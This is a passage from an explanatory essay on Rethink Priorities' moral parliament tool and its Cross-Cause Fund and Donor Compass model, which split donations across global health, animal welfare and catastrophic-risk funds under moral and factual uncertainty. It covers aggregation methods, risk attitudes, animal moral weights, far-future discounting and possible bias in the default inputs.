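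The team then made the scale ten times larger. Many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund, and it did well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting. The change makes no difference to some worldviews, such as one that counts only people alive now and so places no extra value on a longer or happier future. Approval voting favours projects with broad support, so a project doesn't benefit when the worldviews that already support it do so more strongly.

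A factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about the scale of such a project. The scale depends heavily on the length and size of the future, as in the 2023 model, and also on how well people will live and how much of that future the fund deserves credit for. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this and said it had chosen default scales that gave intuitive rankings of the projects under each worldview. That makes the defaults reasonable for teaching people how the tool works, but a donor can't cite the rankings as evidence that the intuitions were right.

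Users can make almost any project win by changing the scales. With a large enough scale, Artists Without Borders, the team's token arts project, comes first under nearly every worldview except negative utilitarianism, which values only the reduction of suffering. The team concluded that, for the worldviews popular among effective altruists, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral ones.

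The second demonstration modelled the effective altruism movement using a 2019 survey. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. The team gave two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians, a quarter of them negative utilitarians. The rest included a large group of egalitarians, to represent people who focus mainly on the treatment of animals.

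This parliament considered nine projects, three for each cause:

- My Favorite Theory strongly favoured global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI and pandemics.
- Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp and AI.
- Ranked-choice voting gave everything to shrimp, though in this tool it always funds a single project.
- Approval voting spread the money across causes, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects.
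- The Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it most widely.

The team assumed diminishing returns, which encourage diversification, but found the same general pattern without them. The results are a poor guide to what effective altruists should fund now, because the survey is seven years old and didn't measure how uncertain each respondent was, and the projects are hypothetical. But the results do show that people who agree on the credences and the facts can still disagree about whether to concentrate their money or spread it.

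Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, found an even wider range when he used the tool with credence spread across various ethical theories. Davis (2025) reports in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that changing only the method could send at least 75% of the money to global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks. Adding one project on pest control to a list of nine also changed the Borda result substantially.

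Davis thinks the case for any one method is weak. Philosophers have worked seriously on the question only since about 2000, and their arguments rely heavily on intuitions that other philosophers don't share. He sees this as a reason to diversify across methods. Diversifying in response to disagreement seems sensible, but it is itself a way of combining the methods and needs its own justification. The team's 2026 model takes a weighted average of several methods, which still requires someone to choose the weights.

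One reader of the launch post said he would give to whatever was most cost-effective, since he was confident in both hedonistic utilitarianism and maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The team agreed that the tool couldn't change the donations of someone completely certain of both, but questioned whether that certainty was warranted. They also suggested that the tool could help him coordinate with people who disagreed. Another reader thought the tool might help even people who had considered every argument and still felt torn, and the team agreed.

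Donors who need the tool may struggle to use it. In a funding request, Rethink Priorities said that potential users had found it too complex to use with the donors they advised, and proposed a short quiz about trade-offs to set up a donor's profile. A 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and others, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, offers some evidence for that approach. In the study, models inferred from people's choices between pairs of options predicted their later choices better than models the people had specified themselves.

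### Why the final split may not be proportional

Even if every worldview starts with a share of the budget equal to its credence, the money may not end up divided that way. "Bargaining among worldviews", an essay in the series that introduced the tool, discusses this. Rethink Priorities lists the essay among Clatterbuck's articles, and the staff pages *Derek Shiller* and *Arvo Muñoz Morán* list it among theirs.

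The simplest bargain is a compromise. Two donors with $100 each and different favourite projects may prefer to give $200 together to a third project if both think it is nearly as good as their own favourite. Without diminishing returns, each donor must think the third project at least half as good as their favourite, because it would get $200 instead of the $100 they would have given their favourite. According to the essay, few such deals are likely between the usual effective altruist worldviews, because the group that matters most in each worldview matters much less in the others.

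A trade can work with less agreement. If one donor supports gun rights and another supports gun control, their gifts may cancel out, so both could do better by giving to Oxfam instead. Effective altruists who fund global health may have a similar conflict with those who fund animal welfare, because people tend to eat more meat as they become richer. The global health donors could avoid the projects most likely to expand factory farming, in return for the animal welfare donors avoiding projects that burden the world's poorest people.

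Delegates for different worldviews can also make deals across time. A delegate who expects rapid progress in AI could borrow from the global health budget now and promise to repay more if the progress doesn't come. Or they could ask for a loan on the grounds that AI safety money is most useful in the next decade. But when repayment is due, the borrower may have run out of money or found a new emergency that seems more important than keeping the promise.

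A single large funder can enforce such deals between its departments, but it's harder to see how scattered small donors could. Reputation may help, because a scandal in one part of the effective altruism movement can reduce donations to the others, which gives each part a reason to consider the rest. The essay acknowledges that, for an individual donor with mixed credences, bargaining may be only a metaphor.

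### Parliaments for narrower choices

The team later let users replace the tool's projects, worldviews and moral dimensions by editing a spreadsheet. Clatterbuck created four parliaments to show how this works. The most speculative one is about how to build the effective altruism movement. The team declines to endorse that parliament's conclusions in Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* because it lacks reliable data on the projects.

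The health policy parliament assigns all its projects the same scale to isolate disagreements about values. With equal numbers of delegates for six worldviews, maximizing expected choiceworthiness allocates the whole COVID-19 budget to vaccine research if returns don't diminish. If they do, Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that only a slight majority of the budget goes to vaccine projects.

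GiveWell leaves farmed animals out of its estimates, so another parliament adds them to GiveWell's moral weights. One of the charities this parliament can fund is Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families. Rethink Priorities found that Heifer's score fell from 826 to 366 when the animals were counted. When all the delegates used GiveWell's weights, the parliament gave Heifer about 18% of the money under expected choiceworthiness. Heifer got less after the parliament added an equal number of delegates who count farmed animals, and even less under maximin.

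The fourth parliament divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. It assumes $1 million can help 1.5 billion shrimp but only 50 million chickens. With the team's usual moral weights, shrimp and insects do best by a wide margin, even for highly risk-averse donors. With much lower weights based on traits such as neuron counts, chickens do best. A chicken then counts for 0.037 of a human and a shrimp for 0.00088, a difference large enough to outweigh the greater number of shrimp helped.

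When Clatterbuck gave the different views equal numbers of delegates, maximin chose chickens, while Borda and ranked-choice voting chose shrimp. The Moral Marketplace split the money among all four groups. Under Nash bargaining, the delegates in this case did reach an agreement, which moved the fish money to the other three groups.

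## The Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass

The Portfolio Builder deals with attitudes to risk and the Moral Parliament with moral disagreement, but donors usually have to deal with both at once. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a model that combines the two. It compares eight funds that donors can give to today, whereas the earlier tools compared broad causes or hypothetical projects, and its results are used to allocate real donations.

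Donors can use the model in two ways. The Cross-Cause Fund pools their gifts and divides them according to Rethink Priorities' own assumptions, without charging a fee. Donor Compass is a free tool that shows users how to divide their giving based on their own assumptions. Its quiz has four questions with preset answers, and an advanced mode lets users set all the worldview inputs and choose how to combine worldviews. *Donor Compass* recommends Rethink Priorities' default split for most donors. Those who give the fund more than $500,000 can submit a Donor Compass result as their preferred split.

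Rethink Priorities credits the work to its Worldview Investigations and Interdisciplinary Research teams. Marcus Davis named Carmen van Schoubroeck as the project lead and said he had chosen some inputs himself, including the aggregation methods. Rethink Priorities doesn't attribute any particular part of the model to Clatterbuck.

### How the model divides $200 million

The first step is to simulate what each fund achieves, in units that suit its work:

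| Cause | Funds | Main units |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell All Grants Fund; Lead Exposure Action Fund | Years of life saved, years of disability averted, one-year doublings of income |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund; the Navigation Fund's general farm animal and cage-free funds | Years of suffering averted, by type of animal |
| Global catastrophic risks | Sentinel Bio (biosecurity); Longview Philanthropy's AI and nuclear weapons funds | Expected years of life saved by preventing catastrophes |

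Some of the evidence behind the simulations is rough. For cage-free campaigns, the team combined two estimates of how many hens The Humane League, an animal charity, helps per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators' best guess was 11, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League's own figure was 2. The team multiplied this figure by 6 to 15 because campaigns make reforms happen sooner, then cut the result by 70% because additional donations would probably help fewer hens per dollar than past ones. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar.

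A reader of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the announcement of the fund's first payments, pointed out that the evaluator's figure was also an average of past spending and needed a discount too. Cutting the evaluator's figure by 30% would lower the combined estimate to about 8. The team agreed that it needed figures for the next dollar spent but had found only averages. It thought other inputs mattered more to the final split.

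The second step is to define worldviews. The model launched with 14, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and view of the future. A worldview originally had one discount factor for each of six periods, from the first five years to 500 years and beyond. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now separates two reasons for discounting. A "wash-out" factor allows for a future that is smaller than expected or for effects that fade, such as the benefits of a new law disappearing within a century. A "cluelessness" factor allows for the possibility that any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary, for example because nobody can tell whether the law will help or harm people in 2500.

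In the third step, the model scores every fund under every worldview. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples based on data from March 2026 and the older discount factors. One worldview counts only humans, maximises expected value and gives effects after 500 years a weight of 0.1. Under this worldview, the model estimates that a million dollars for GiveWell's fund saves about 11,700 years of life in the first five years and 1,300 later, or about 12,900 after discounting. Including the benefits of less disability and higher incomes raises the score to about 20,000. Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ because the model credits it with around 10³² years of life in the distant future.

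A second worldview is the same except that it distrusts the best outcomes. It counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, an outcome at percentile p gets this weight:

weight = 100^(−(p − 97.5)/1.5)

The weight is 1% at the 99th percentile, and outcomes above the 99.9th count for nothing. The model then rescales the weights so that they average 1. This one change makes all the catastrophic-risk scores negative:

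| Fund | Expected value | Distrusting the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The signs change partly because the rule, unlike the Portfolio Builder's tail exclusion, discounts rare benefits but counts rare harms in full. A project that is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it can therefore still get a negative score. Rethink Priorities concedes that the 2.5% cut-off is a judgment call and that a different threshold would have changed the results.

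Finally, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time. Each fund's score falls as it receives money, so other funds eventually overtake it. In an example with $100 million and larger increments, under the first worldview, $60 million goes to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. The model doesn't distinguish between extra money that is less likely to succeed and extra money that is more likely to backfire, although a risk-averse donor would care about the difference.

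Each of the six aggregation methods, down from nine at launch, splits the whole budget. Suppose a donor has 80% credence in the worldview that discounts the best outcomes and 20% in the one that maximizes expected value. Dividing $10 million by credence gives $8 million to GiveWell's fund and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives Sentinel Bio all $10 million, and would do so at any credence in the second worldview above about 4.4%.

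The final recommendation is the average of the six splits, weighted by the team's credence in each method. A method with 10% credence therefore determines how 10% of the budget is split. In Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the team says it favours bargaining methods, which make it harder for one extreme view to determine where all the money goes.

### The chance that an animal doesn't matter

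The current model separates the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all (its moral status) from how much its welfare counts if it does. Suppose a project spares chickens 100 years of suffering. If chickens certainly suffer half as much as humans, the project is equivalent to sparing humans 50 years of suffering. If there is a 50% chance that chickens suffer as much as humans and a 50% chance that they feel nothing, it is equivalent to sparing humans either 100 years or none.

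The expected value is 50 in both cases, so a single weight of 0.5 would not show which one is a gamble. A risk-averse donor would value the gamble less. Under DMREU at k = 1.54, the certain benefit scores 50 and the gamble about 34.

How much the separation matters depends on the attitude to risk. The rule that discounts the top 2.5% of outcomes would lower this gamble's score only to about 49, because it hardly affects a benefit that occurs half the time. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes another profile that multiplies harms by five. That would leave the score at 50, because at worst the project achieves nothing. Weighted-linear utility can penalise the gamble more, because it gives large benefits less weight.

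### How AI affects the split

The model treats AI both as one of the extinction risks that the funds try to reduce and as something that may change how well their other work goes. AI could speed up medical research, for example, or make a charity's plans obsolete. Rethink Priorities represents this effect on other work with a multiplier for each fund, which is below 1 if AI is likely to make the fund less cost-effective and above 1 if AI is likely to make it more so. The model accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's work short.

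The launch version cut the scores of all funds outside AI safety by 40%. Davis said he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, and then used his own judgment. A reader doubted that ordinary animal welfare projects deserved so much money when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis replied that the charities could adapt, and that AI might make it far cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. The reader suspected that many organisations would be slow to change.

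Davis also said that raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI safety. It would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The March scores help explain why AI safety would gain so little. A 90% cut lowers Sentinel Bio's expected-value score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still slightly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. Under the worldview that distrusts the best outcomes, the AI fund's score is negative, so cutting the other funds' scores can't make it worth funding.

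The AI fund's share therefore depends heavily on how much of the total extinction risk comes from AI, biology and nuclear war, and on how much each fund can reduce that risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that these estimates are very uncertain and that small changes in the shares of risk can shift much of the budget. On the *Cross-Cause Fund* home page, the team says it is less confident in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation.

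Davis thought the exact size of the cut mattered less than its ambiguity. A 40% cut could mean that a project will do 40% less good, or that it has a 40% chance of doing none. These should count differently under risk-averse worldviews, as with the chickens.

### The recommended split and the first payments

Rethink Priorities dated the Cross-Cause Fund's initial allocation May 18, 2026. According to readers of the launch post, it gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The other 54% went to global health and catastrophic risks. The team posts each fund's current percentage on the home page and updates it as it revises the model.

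Animal welfare still gets a relatively large share. Rethink Priorities explains that animals are numerous and cheap to help, and that the results are easier to observe than a reduction in extinction risk. But some worldviews give animals little weight and others give a great deal to future people. Animal funds also run out of excellent opportunities sooner than global health funds do.

Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round of payments distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. That is less than 0.5% of the $200 million the model assumes. Rethink Priorities plans on a larger scale because it considers each gift part of a "megadonor" that will eventually fill the best funds. This makes sense if enough other people give. If they don't, some of the money may go to funds that the model would recommend only after better ones had filled up.

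The team aims to pass donations on within eight weeks when a fund has strong opportunities ready. It holds some money back, partly because the recommended amount could be several times a fund's current budget.

### Can the far future be contained?

One reader asked whether the results could hinge on whether the weight for effects 500 or more years away was zero. The team confirmed that they could, since any weight meaningfully above zero gives extinction projects enormous scores. In the March example, Sentinel Bio would still beat GiveWell's fund if the weight fell from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁷. The setting runs from 0 to 1, but for a donor who maximises expected value, almost all that matters is whether it is zero.

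The team responded by using several worldviews. At launch, five of the 14, with 30% of the total credence, ignored everything more than 100 years away. Risk aversion can also steer money away from projects that might permanently damage the future. These measures stop the far future from determining the whole split, but how much of the budget it does determine then depends on the credences, and the team concedes there is no clear-cut way to set those.

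The enormous scores also depend on a forecast. Laura Duffy said the model largely assumes that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity survives this period. If the risk instead stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. At today's population, that is about 8 trillion years of life, far less than 10³². Duffy acknowledged that the risk might stay flat, or rise and fall many times, and wanted to add such futures to the model. The team chose the current assumption partly because it made the calculation manageable and partly because many people who work on extinction risk accept it.

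Another reader asked why the model includes effects after 500 years but leaves out ants and termites in the soil. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens need, and therefore how much land farmers use. The reader estimated that the effect on soil insects could be much larger than the effect on the hens, though he didn't know whether it would be good or bad. Duffy replied that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, but that nobody knows even the direction of the effect on soil animals.

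Her distinction is reasonable, but agreement that extinction is bad doesn't show that a particular project makes it less likely, and the team's simulations include a chance that the projects increase the risk. A third reader thought the model should leave out the far future and soil animals. Users of the advanced mode can set the far future to zero.

### The quiz and the people behind the defaults

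The quiz offers fewer choices. At launch, its lowest nonzero option for animals valued a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. The reader who had asked about soil animals said many reasonable people would choose a much lower value that was still above zero. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans, so a value based on neuron counts would be about 1,000 times smaller than that option.

Davis replied that testers had wanted a simple quiz and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. The missing range could still affect many users, because projects can help huge numbers of shrimp for little money. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can substantially change the animal welfare allocation.

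A different reader worried about who had set the defaults. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests and concluded that the team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks, with nobody especially interested in global health. Davis replied that he didn't consider any effective altruist organisation unbiased on this question, including his own. But he said the researchers on the reader's list, taken from the Worldview Investigations Team's web page, were not the project's main contributors. Van Schoubroeck had started out in global health research, and Davis had started a global health charity. Davis asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong.

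The reader answered that excellent economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached opposite conclusions because they started from different assumptions. Davis liked the comparison and wished other groups would build rival models. His request for specific errors is fair where evidence can settle the question, but it's harder to meet when the dispute is over an input like the original 40% AI cut, which could be biased without being clearly wrong.

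Financial ties are another possible source of bias. Rethink Priorities has received grants from, or done commissioned research for, the organisations behind seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It discloses these relationships and says that it analyses the funds independently and has no direct role in their grant decisions. Outsiders can inspect the inputs and rerun the model with their own, but the team has not yet published the detailed sensitivity analysis showing which of its judgments matter most.
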